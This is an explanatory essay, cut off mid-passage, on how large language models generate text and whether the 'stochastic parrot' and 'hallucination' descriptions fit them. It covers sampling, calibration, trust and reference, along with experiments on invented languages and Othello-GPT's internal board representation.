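# "Stochastic parrot" and "hallucination" as descriptions of large language models, and what they imply about trust

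## How a language model produces text, and what it would mean to trust it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to write software, summarise documents and ask about their health. Two phrases have shaped much of the argument over how far to trust the output. "Stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper, describes a language model as stitching words together by probability, without reference to meaning. "Hallucination" is the usual name for output that its source or the facts do not support. Each phrase implies a picture of how the model works, and anyone who accepts that picture will expect some failures and overlook others. Judging those expectations requires a rough understanding of what the model does.

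### From a prompt to a sentence

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A short common word is usually one token, and a long rare one may take several. The mathematician Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, describes a language model as a function. Its input is the context, meaning all the tokens so far, and its output is a probability distribution over the tokens that could come next. Choosing a token from that distribution is a separate step.

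Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens. In this example, only four tokens are possible, which keeps the sums short. Their probabilities, in the second column, are invented.

| Next token | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 80% | 97.3% | 54.6% |
| Sydney | 12% | 2.2% | 21.2% |
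| a | 5% | 0.4% | 13.7% |
| Melbourne | 3% | 0.1% | 10.6% |

The software around the model then picks one token. Greedy choice always takes the most likely token, which here is "Canberra". Random sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so over 100 runs it would produce "Canberra" about 80 times, "Sydney" about 12 times and "Melbourne" about 3 times, and the remaining 5 answers would begin with something like "a planned city called Canberra". About 15 of the 100 answers would be false, even though the most likely token is correct. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, while high ones make the probabilities more equal.

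If the most likely token is wrong, always choosing it repeats the error on every run. Always choosing the most likely text can also make for poor prose. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that, with the models of its day, searching for the most probable text led to bland or incoherent output and to repetitive loops. It proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the top tokens that together hold most of the probability. With a cut-off of 90%, the example keeps "Canberra" and "Sydney", and "Sydney" now turns up 13% of the time, slightly more than before. The cut-off removes "a", which would have started a true sentence, but keeps "Sydney", which is false, because it selects tokens only by probability.

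After drawing each token, the software adds it to the context and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the reply. Each token therefore affects the probabilities of those that follow. In Kontorovich's illustration of the danger for long arguments, each of 1,000 steps is right 99% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole argument is right with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. But independence is a strong assumption. The figure no longer applies if a system can repair a bad step before building on it, either by reviewing its work or by running it through a checking program.

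### Why probable text is often true

No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Probable text is still true much of the time, because people who write about the same fact tend to agree on it, while their mistakes differ. When many people make the same mistake, as with Sydney, that mistake also becomes more probable.

Some facts also follow patterns, but others are arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts spelling, which a model can learn from regularities across many examples, with birthdays, where knowing a thousand people's dates does not help with the next person's. The paper proves that a model that fits the distribution of its training text well should still produce plausible falsehoods about arbitrary facts like these, even if the text contains no errors. The proof does not depend on the model working one word at a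 time, so "it only predicts the next word" does not fully explain these falsehoods.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that most of the knowledge in web text appears infrequently, and that models can lose or distort this rarer knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that do not exist, cites several earlier studies which found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. Medicine and law are full of rare terms, and many people ask chatbots medical or legal questions because they lack the expertise themselves. To them, a fluent paragraph about an obscure drug looks as sound as one about a common drug.

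### The model and the product around it

A chatbot's model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, developers have the network repeatedly predict the next token of existing text, and adjust its weights (the numbers that make up the network) so that the actual next token becomes more probable. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because the training text also contains lists of questions. Post-training then changes what the model tends to produce by adjusting the same weights further, using instructions paired with good responses, human ratings, or tasks whose answers a program can check.

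The psychologist Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that many disputes about these systems go wrong by failing to distinguish the stages. Calling a model a next-token predictor accurately describes the mechanism, but it is a mistake to treat the pretraining objective as a limit on what the finished product can do. That product surrounds the model with standing instructions, filters, stored user data, search and other tools. For example, the model may output a database query. The software runs the query and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Every call still ends in a distribution over next tokens, but the loop as a whole can do things the model alone cannot.

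Lin's first example is GeneGPT, which connected the language model Codex to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. On a genomics test it scored 0.83, against 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without such tools, though some of that gap could come from differences between the models. A second example avoids this problem by comparing the same model with and without search results. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions, adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by between 32.6% and 49.0%. Both systems are old now, and their scores matter less than how much they improved without any change to the underlying predictor.

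The product can also restrict what a model says. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Lin reports that in the company's own app, filters on the server interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and that post-training has also made the model itself refuse some questions. Independent groups have since altered the weights to make versions that answer, so the name "DeepSeek-R1" covers several systems that behave differently.

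Where the information came from also matters to a user who wants to check an answer. It may come from the weights, which Lin describes as a lossy compression of the training data, or from a document that the software has placed in the context. A document gives the user something to compare the answer with. An error rate for the model alone is therefore a poor guide to the product, which may be more or less reliable, since search can fetch a bad page and a tool can carry out a mistaken command. Lin leaves open whether any of these systems genuinely understands.

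### Confidence and calibration

A system that is sometimes wrong is easier to use if its confidence means something. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. On 100 of them it gives a confidence of 90% and gets 70 right; on the other 100 it gives 60% and gets 60 right. Its confidence is accurate on the latter group and 20 points too high on the former. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

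ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers, so the example gives ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. If it assigns 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right, its calibration is perfect, but a user can't tell from the confidence scores which answers are right.

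Post-training seems to worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six downloadable models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but raised calibration error by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. The models assigned higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer in the user's message. The largest model has 70 billion parameters, and the size of the effect may well differ in the strongest commercial systems.

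Those first figures come from token probabilities, which most users never see. Users may instead see a confidence stated in words or as a percentage, and this can be far off. *BAS* (2026) tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found calibration errors that were typically between 60% and 90%. A statistical correction fitted on a separate set of questions reduced the errors to low single digits, but it will work only to the extent that those questions resemble the ones users ask. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information inside the models about their own accuracy, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Steering the stated confidence towards this internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. An overconfident answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks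 a better internal estimate of its accuracy.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its output. A student who doubts a chatbot's answer but pastes it into an essay relies on the chatbot without trusting it. In an experiment with 500 participants, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some people a series of cards about the risks of using language models and others only a generic disclaimer. The cards lowered trust in the models for health information by a little under half a standard deviation, but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on one. These results are self-reported, so they don't show how participants would have acted.

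Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", a stated thing the system should do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. A chatbot might then be trustworthy for tidying the grammar of a letter but not for drug doses. People can trust a system that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. The paper calls trust warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, and proposes testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether the user's trust falls. Trust that rests on a polished interface would not fall. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads people to avoid a useful tool.

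Whether a system deserves trust for a given task depends on how often its output is right, whether it signals when it may be wrong, whether anyone can catch its errors, and who is responsible for them.

The error rate a user can accept depends on the task. Kontorovich points out that one badly chosen word doesn't ruin a long poem, while one false step can ruin a proof. Calibrated confidence and abstentions, such as the reply "I don't know", help users direct their attention.

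Catching errors can matter more than making few of them. Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He would gladly use a system that wrote ten a year if each came with a proof that had passed a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step down to the axioms. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Most everyday uses have no such checker. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a few minutes, but a patient can usually test medical advice only by asking somebody else.

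Responsibility falls on people and organisations. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin cites, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

### What a metaphor carries over

Few users will work through any of this, and most will rely on a comparison. A metaphor explains an unfamiliar thing through a familiar one and brings expectations with it. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) calls these expectations candidate inferences. The mind projects them from the known case to the new one, and they need checking because they may be wrong. In the common comparison of electricity to water, analysed in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983), wires correspond to pipes and voltage to pressure, so one would correctly expect a higher voltage to drive more current. Some mismatches are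 obvious, such as water being wet, but others are harder to spot: water pours out of a cut pipe, whereas cutting a wire stops the current. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses the term "neutral analogy" for features of the familiar thing whose counterparts nobody has yet established. A parrot repeats sounds it has heard, and one would not expect a new proof from it. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, often for a limited time, and may see perfectly well the rest of the day. Most of these features are neutral analogy for a language model until someone checks whether they apply.

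## The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper and the argument behind it

The argument behind the parrot comparison appeared in 2020, a year before the phrase, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Early language models such as Google's BERT were scoring well on comprehension tests, and many researchers described this as understanding. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, no matter how much of it there is.

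### The octopus on the cable

Their case depends on two definitions. Form is the part of language that anyone can observe, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) where someone could use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means working out which i the speaker meant by e. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want the window closed or may only be making conversation, and the host uses the situation to tell which one. The intent concerns something outside language, here the window.

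A language model trains on expressions without the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are paired. Similarly, someone with a telephone directory that is missing its column of numbers can't recover them by studying the names. Their conclusion applies only to training on form alone. If the data also connect text to something else, such as pictures, a system could learn as much meaning as those connections contain.

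To show what goes missing, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is very good at spotting patterns, but it can't see the islands and knows no English at first. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then it cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

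O handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the building instructions and asks how it worked. O can't build one because it doesn't know which things in the world "coconut" and "rope" stand for. But it has noticed that B used to praise messages like this, so it sends praise, and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller attribute this success entirely to A, who takes the reply as the opinion of someone who understood the catapult. Later an angry bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O can't help, because praise is useless here and it has nothing better to offer.

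The catapult example shows how an exchange can seem to succeed when only one side understands it. The bear example goes further by implying that a system trained on form will fail at certain requests, which anyone can test. Bender and Koller tried a plea about a bear and some sticks on OpenAI's GPT-2, which gave useless replies. They also argued that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and do the sum. A defender of the argument can point out that post-training makes a chatbot more than a pure language model, but base models from GPT-3 onwards can also add small numbers.

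The bear example understates how much information text contains. The octopus had overheard only two people's messages, while a large model has trained on survival guides, accounts of bear attacks and instructions for catapults, many written by people who had dealt with the real things. The way people write about ropes reflects what ropes do, unlike the numbers in a telephone directory, which bear no relation to the names. How much a system can learn about the world from such patterns is an empirical question, and the prediction that the octopus would fail was too strong. This doesn't affect the definition of meaning, since an octopus that gave excellent advice about bears might still intend nothing by it.

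### What the 2021 paper added

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") turned this argument into a warning about risk. Much of the paper concerns the financial cost and environmental harm of ever larger models, the biases in text from the web, and training datasets too large for anyone to document. The parrot comparison appears late, in a section on why people mistake machine text for meaningful language.

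"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that the coherence people see in a language model's text comes from the reader. In conversation, people interpret each other's words by keeping track of what the other person believes and wants. Readers do the same with a writer they have never met, forming a partial picture of the person from the page, and they still do it when the text comes from a machine. But the paper argues that a language model's text has no communicative intention behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

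This affects trust because readers usually assume that someone is accountable for a statement. Bender and colleagues warn that synthetic text can enter conversations without any person or organisation being accountable for its truth. Fluency adds to the risk because clumsy wording would at least alert readers. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation software rendered his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The readers mistook the software's error for what the man meant.

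A footnote in the paper distinguishes communicative intention from mere steering of a model's style or topic by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. The ruling against Air Canada established that the airline was accountable for its chatbot's output, although nothing about the model had changed. Either the chatbot's sentences had an intention behind them all along, or liability after the event is not enough to supply one. Users can ask who will be held accountable for an error without resolving that question, and courts, contracts and companies can change who that is.

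Salvaggio (2026), a writer and artist sympathetic to the passage, goes through it sentence by sentence and keeps mainly this part. In his version, a stochastic parrot is a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. He has more trouble with the paper's claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, since much of the web consists of people doing just that, although the data record only their words, not their intent. He also finds it hard to accept that the generated text reflects no model of the reader, because an entire industry tunes these systems for an imagined reader.

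In his view, access to a live train timetable makes a model more useful but changes little about meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text. The timetable still helps a passenger a great deal, since they mostly need to know whether the train has left.

### How Bender restates it

The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. The American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT", and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot too. In the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* debate, Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued over whether chatbots understand, and "parrots" in the title referred to Bender's side.

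Bender has tried to narrow the phrase's meaning. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview from October 2024, she says that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, which undoubtedly has some kind of inner life. When an interviewer objected that models produce new text, she replied that "stochastic" covers this, because the output is random, according to a probability distribution, so the repetition need not be word for word. She also thinks the phrase describes models without insulting them, and becomes an insult only when somebody applies it to people.

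The authors felt on "thin ice" with this part of the paper because in late 2020 most language models were components of larger systems. In speech recognition, for example, a language model helped choose between possible transcriptions, while the content came from the person speaking. Since then, companies have begun offering generated text as a source of information, so the warning applies more widely than it did when they wrote it.

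In June 2026, Bender told IEEE Spectrum that the phrase was never a label for all AI, only for language models that generate synthetic text, according to the news site AInauten's summary of the interview, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*. She limits it this way because "AI" also covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and much else, as she explains in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia entry from the same month. She regards the shared name as marketing that gives one technology credit for another's successes. A success in protein folding is therefore no evidence against her claim about language models. The phrase is harder to apply to products in which a language model calls a search engine or a proof checker, because it then describes only one part of the system that produces the answer.

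The entry supports the point about readers with the example of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built from simple rules. It turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would lose the illusion, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. This is good evidence that people attribute a mind to a program on very little basis, but it doesn't show whether a later program is as simple as ELIZA was.

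### Correct "just by chance"

Bender drew a much stronger conclusion in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024. According to *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, a report in the student newspaper The Student Life, she told the audience that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball. She makes a similar remark in the interview with Costello and colleagues, arguing that the model is always predicting a likely next word.

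That reason supports the claim that the process does not aim at truth, whereas the toy suggests that the output has no correlation with truth. Neither claim implies the other. Tree rings don't aim at anything, but they record a tree's age because the tree adds one each year. A sincere witness with a hopeless memory tries to tell the truth but fails.

The argument that language models don't aim at truth is a good one for pretraining, which favours the actual next token whether the sentence is true or false. Post-training on problems with checkable answers complicates the argument, because it favours correct answers, at least on those problems. Training on human ratings does so less reliably, since people may reward an answer for sounding right. Whether any of this training makes a model "aim" at truth depends on what counts as an aim.

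The absence of correlation is easier to test. A Magic 8 Ball shows one of 20 fixed replies, of which ten mean yes, five mean no and five put the question off. It therefore gives a yes half the time, whatever the truth is. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a yes on the odds that the true answer is yes:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(says yes | truth is yes) / P(says yes | truth is no)

For the Magic 8 Ball, the fraction is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so its answer leaves the odds unchanged. Being right "by chance" in this sense requires a fraction of 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot says yes to 85% of the questions whose true answer is yes and to 15% of those whose true answer is no. The fraction is then 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and a yes from the chatbot raises a 50% probability to 85%.

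Language models do far better than chance on many subjects. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap*, a neurobiologist's critique of the parrot argument and its relatives, cites a 2025 experiment by Loru and colleagues on the credibility of news sources. Six language models agreed with expert ratings between 85% and 97% of the time, while human non-experts did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless described the models' performance as an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words instead of reasoning about the source. They may be right about the method, since the training text probably contains plenty of comment on which outlets are unreliable, and perhaps some of the ratings themselves. But the models' answers still matched the experts' far more often than guesses would have.

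A system can beat chance and still be wrong most of the time. Gilestro also cites a mathematics system built on Google's Gemini, which worked on 700 open problems from mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. It produced apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians checked and found correct. That is under 1%, but random text would practically never contain a proof of even one.

The correlation comes from the people who wrote the training text, and it is strongest for well-recorded facts. A model that correctly states an arbitrary, rarely mentioned fact, such as a stranger's birthday, is right almost "by chance".

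In the lecture Bender also dismissed the idea that retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to use, would solve the problem. She said that papier-mâché made of good data is still papier-mâché. But search results improved GPT-4's performance on the FreshQA test, which could not have happened if its output were unrelated to the facts in its context. Her point about sources is stronger. Users can judge the origin of a page they find through a search engine, but text from a model alone has no particular author. A user may therefore have a correct answer without a good reason to believe it, which is perhaps the most charitable reading of "by chance".

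Bender is more careful in a footnote to her encyclopedia entry than in the lecture. She writes that claims about a system's capabilities remain unsupported without a theory of how it beats a random baseline. This argument calls for an explanation but allows that the system may beat the baseline.

The two claims lead people to check answers differently. Someone who takes the Magic 8 Ball comparison literally has no reason to check an obscure drug dose more carefully than the capital of Australia, because both answers would be equally worthless. Someone who believes only that the process isn't directed at truth will ask whether anything else makes a particular answer likely to be true, such as a large amount of text that agrees on it, a document in the context, or training on problems whose answers can be checked.

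### Several claims under one phrase

People who agree that chatbots are stochastic parrots may agree on little else. At least six different claims go under the name.

| What a speaker may mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model recombines stored word sequences | Correct output that stored sequences cannot explain |
| Its skill is shallow and fails on unfamiliar problems | Steady success on problems unlike the training text |
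| It has no internal model of the world | Finding one, and showing that the output depends on it |
| It intends nothing by its words | Depends on the definition of intending |
| Nobody answers for what it produces | A person or organisation that does |
| It has no inner life | No agreed test |

The idea of stored sequences fits n-gram models, an older technology that estimates the next word from counts of what followed the last few words in its training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, far more than any collection of text could contain, so a table of counts alone has no entry for most of them. Bender and colleagues distinguish n-gram models from newer models, which handle much longer passages, but they class both as systems that predict strings.

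Gilestro also argues from the model's size. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates that its training text took up 30 to 100 times as much, so the model can't be a complete copy of that text. This doesn't refute the other claims. The model could still have memorised particular passages, as language models demonstrably do, and compressing text doesn't by itself amount to understanding it, since ordinary file-compression programs do so without understanding anything.

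The 2021 paper also cited experiments to support its view that no understanding lay behind the test scores of the time. Researchers had removed accidental cues from comprehension tests and shown that the models relied on them. This finding was about particular systems, and a newer model could produce a different result, so this part of the paper is the easiest to update. The claim about internal models can also be tested, and researchers have since found representations that track features of the world in several language models.

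Confusion begins when someone loses an argument about one row of the table and switches to another. For example, someone shown that a model solves unfamiliar problems may reply that it still doesn't mean anything by its solutions. That may be true, but it is no reason to expect the next solution to be wrong. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from a correct proof that someone will take responsibility for the next one, or that the system has experiences.

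### Can anything refute it?

Gilestro accepts that "stochastic parrot" was a reasonable description of BERT and GPT-2, but objects to its continued use. The "mimicry trap" of his title is reasoning that redescribes each success as imitation, so that no performance could count as evidence of intelligence. He asks sceptics to suppose that models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts on new tasks, and that researchers find ever richer representations inside them. He then asks what it would take for sceptics to concede that this is no longer mimicry. Their answer has to be a test that someone could run, that applies equally to people and animals, and that they fix before the results arrive.

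Gilestro's main example of a failure is the philosopher Luciano Floridi. As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires working with meanings, language models work only with the form of text, and therefore they lack intelligence. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise assumes the conclusion unless some observation could show that a model does work with meanings. The bare remark that a model "only predicts the next token" raises a similar worry. Gilestro replies that a brain, at the lowest level, only passes electrical and chemical signals, and nobody infers from this that people can't reason.

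This charge only partly applies to Bender and Koller. They named tasks that they predicted a system trained on form would fail, and they published GPT-2's attempts, so later models could refute their claim. Those predictions have since failed, which leaves their definition of meaning as M, a relation between expressions and communicative intent. A definition like this doesn't need to be falsifiable, any more than the definition of a promise does. It can be useful for asking who is speaking and who is responsible for the words. It can't be used to predict error rates, because a system that intends nothing might make many mistakes or few.

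Gilestro lists this position among the stronger forms of scepticism, describing it as the view that linguistic understanding consists in taking part in social practices, such as making requests and promises and accepting correction. He exempts it from his diagnosis if its holders present it as a condition on meaning and do not use it to deny what the systems can do. Bender's argument fits this description when she writes about intention and accountability, but not when she compares correct answers to those of a toy.

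His own standard also has a weakness. He defines intelligence by what a system can achieve across many environments, so success at tasks counts toward it almost automatically. Someone who cares about responsibility or experience can accept all the test results and still say that his definition leaves out what they were asking about.

### Whether words learned from text can refer

The octopus couldn't have picked out a coconut from a row of objects, and for Bender and Koller this showed that its words had no connection to coconuts. Many philosophers think a speaker can refer to something without being able to pick it out. Hilary Putnam remarked that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. In Saul Kripke's related account of names, someone first names a person or place, others pick up the name,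 and later speakers refer to the same thing through that chain, even when much of what they believe about it is false. The general position, that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, is called externalism.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* People wrote the text that models are trained on, and their words referred to actual cities, trees and mathematicians. If wind happened to carve "Canberra" into a sand dune, the marks would refer to nothing, because they would have no connection to people's use of the name. A model's "Canberra" does come from that use, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for it to refer to the city, even if the model has only ever had text as input.

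Their "may" matters because Kripke's account includes a condition that machines might not meet. A speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet has started a new chain. If reference requires this intention, the question is again whether a model can have intentions, which is where Bender and Koller began. Externalists who require less can say that a word's history of use is enough for it to refer when a model produces it.

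In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière separate five things that people call grounding, including a link to perception and movement, and identify reference as the one at issue. On the theories they draw on, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so, much as parts of the eye acquired the function of responding to light through natural selection. They propose that post-training on human ratings can give a model's internal states such functions, because people's ratings depend partly on whether an answer fits the world. In their view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. One may doubt how often ratings have this effect, because training may favour states that track what people find convincing when raters can't check an answer.

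Experiments can test parts of this dispute, such as whether a model's internal state carries information about a city's location. They can't settle whether information and history are enough for reference, since that depends on which theory of reference one accepts. A sceptic who concedes that a model's words refer can still keep the original definition of meaning, because a word can refer to a city without anyone intending to communicate something about it.

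For a user deciding whether to believe an answer, the question of whether a model's words refer to things matters less than it may seem. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false because "Sydney" refers to Sydney, which is not the capital. If a model's words do refer, its false statements are false in the full sense, and there are just as many of them.

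## Experiments on whether models represent more than word sequences

Experiments can test one version of the parrot claim, although they can't decide what counts as meaning something by a word. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, call this version the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis. It holds that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur near each other and which word orders are common, fully explain a model's behaviour. A model that worked this way could still write new sentences by recombining familiar pieces, but it should fail when the right answer goes against the patterns in its training text and can be worked out only from the meaning of the instruction.

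The word "surface" is essential to the hypothesis. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that if "pattern" could mean a regularity at any level of abstraction, almost anything a model does would count as pattern matching. No result could then count against the hypothesis.

### Instructions for languages that don't exist

Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to several models in plain English, without examples, and asked for text in those languages. They used GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Qwen3 with its step-by-step "thinking" mode on and off, and a base version of Llama 3 with no post-training. Stronger models existed by 2026, but that matters little for a claim about what language models cannot do at all. Each model answered each task 50 times.

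One group of tasks tested whether a model produces odd text only because the prompt contains odd text. The first prompt asked for an ordinary story. The second listed letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as QX, and again asked for an ordinary story. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output.

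| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs shown, ordinary story requested | Story in the new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 (base) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first three rows use outputs from which the researchers removed extra material such as repeated prompts, and the last two use raw outputs. Seeing the pairs made most models use them slightly more often, but this echoing is far too weak to explain the last column. Llama is the exception, since its results for the second and third prompts do not differ significantly.

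Another task used a version of English with a second, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw". One prompt described the extra verb only as irrelevant, while the other added that it should feel random and have no close relation to the first verb. The researchers measured how related the two verbs were by cosine similarity, which is near 1 for words with very similar numerical representations. With the first prompt the median was 0.90, so the models mostly supplied a closely related verb, as would be expected if they favored probable text. The more explicit prompt overcame this tendency, lowering the median to 0.20, and even Llama's fell from 0.87 to 0.34.

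The hardest task was to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into digits and punctuation, following about 17 rules. Zero separates words, 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female and 4 makes it possessive, so "her" becomes 354. "Her mother's cat was" becomes 354075608095. The prompt spells its numbers as words, so the model can't copy these characters from it. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with thinking on had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen3 sometimes matched the answer key exactly. The researchers searched eight large training collections for distinctive phrases from their prompts and answers and found only a few unrelated matches, in an embroidery manual and a forum question about email links.

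These results are strong evidence against the hypothesis as Zimmerman and colleagues define it, because a single kind of behaviour that surface patterns can't explain is enough to refute it. They are weaker evidence about pretraining alone, because Llama, the only base model, showed a clear effect with the verbs but almost none elsewhere. The study looked only at outputs, and it doesn't claim that the models reason or that they understand as people do. The results don't affect Bender and Koller's point about intentions.

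### A board inside a game predictor

Researchers can also look for representations inside a model. In the best-known attempt, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, which a list of moves doesn't include.

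The model, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can use. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with one particular move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on sequences absent from its training data.

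They then looked for the board in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a game. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to identify from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 25% when applied to an untrained network, so most of the information came from the model's training.

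Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, much as a book can sit unread on a shelf. Li and colleagues therefore changed the board inside the model. They picked a square, defined an altered board B′ in which that square had a different state, and adjusted the activations x step by step until the probe read the altered board:

x′ = x − α × ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading of the board, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. The model then continued its computation from the edited activations. If it used the board represented there, the moves it predicted should be legal on B′, even though its input moves were unchanged.

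In 1,000 test positions, the edited model's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. In another 1,000 positions, which no sequence of legal moves could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible positions are the better test because the training games can't contain statistics about them.

One objection was that the successful probes were more flexible than simple linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations and had failed on more than 20% of squares. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a flexible probe might itself work out the board from traces of the moves, in which case the probe, rather than the model, would represent the board.

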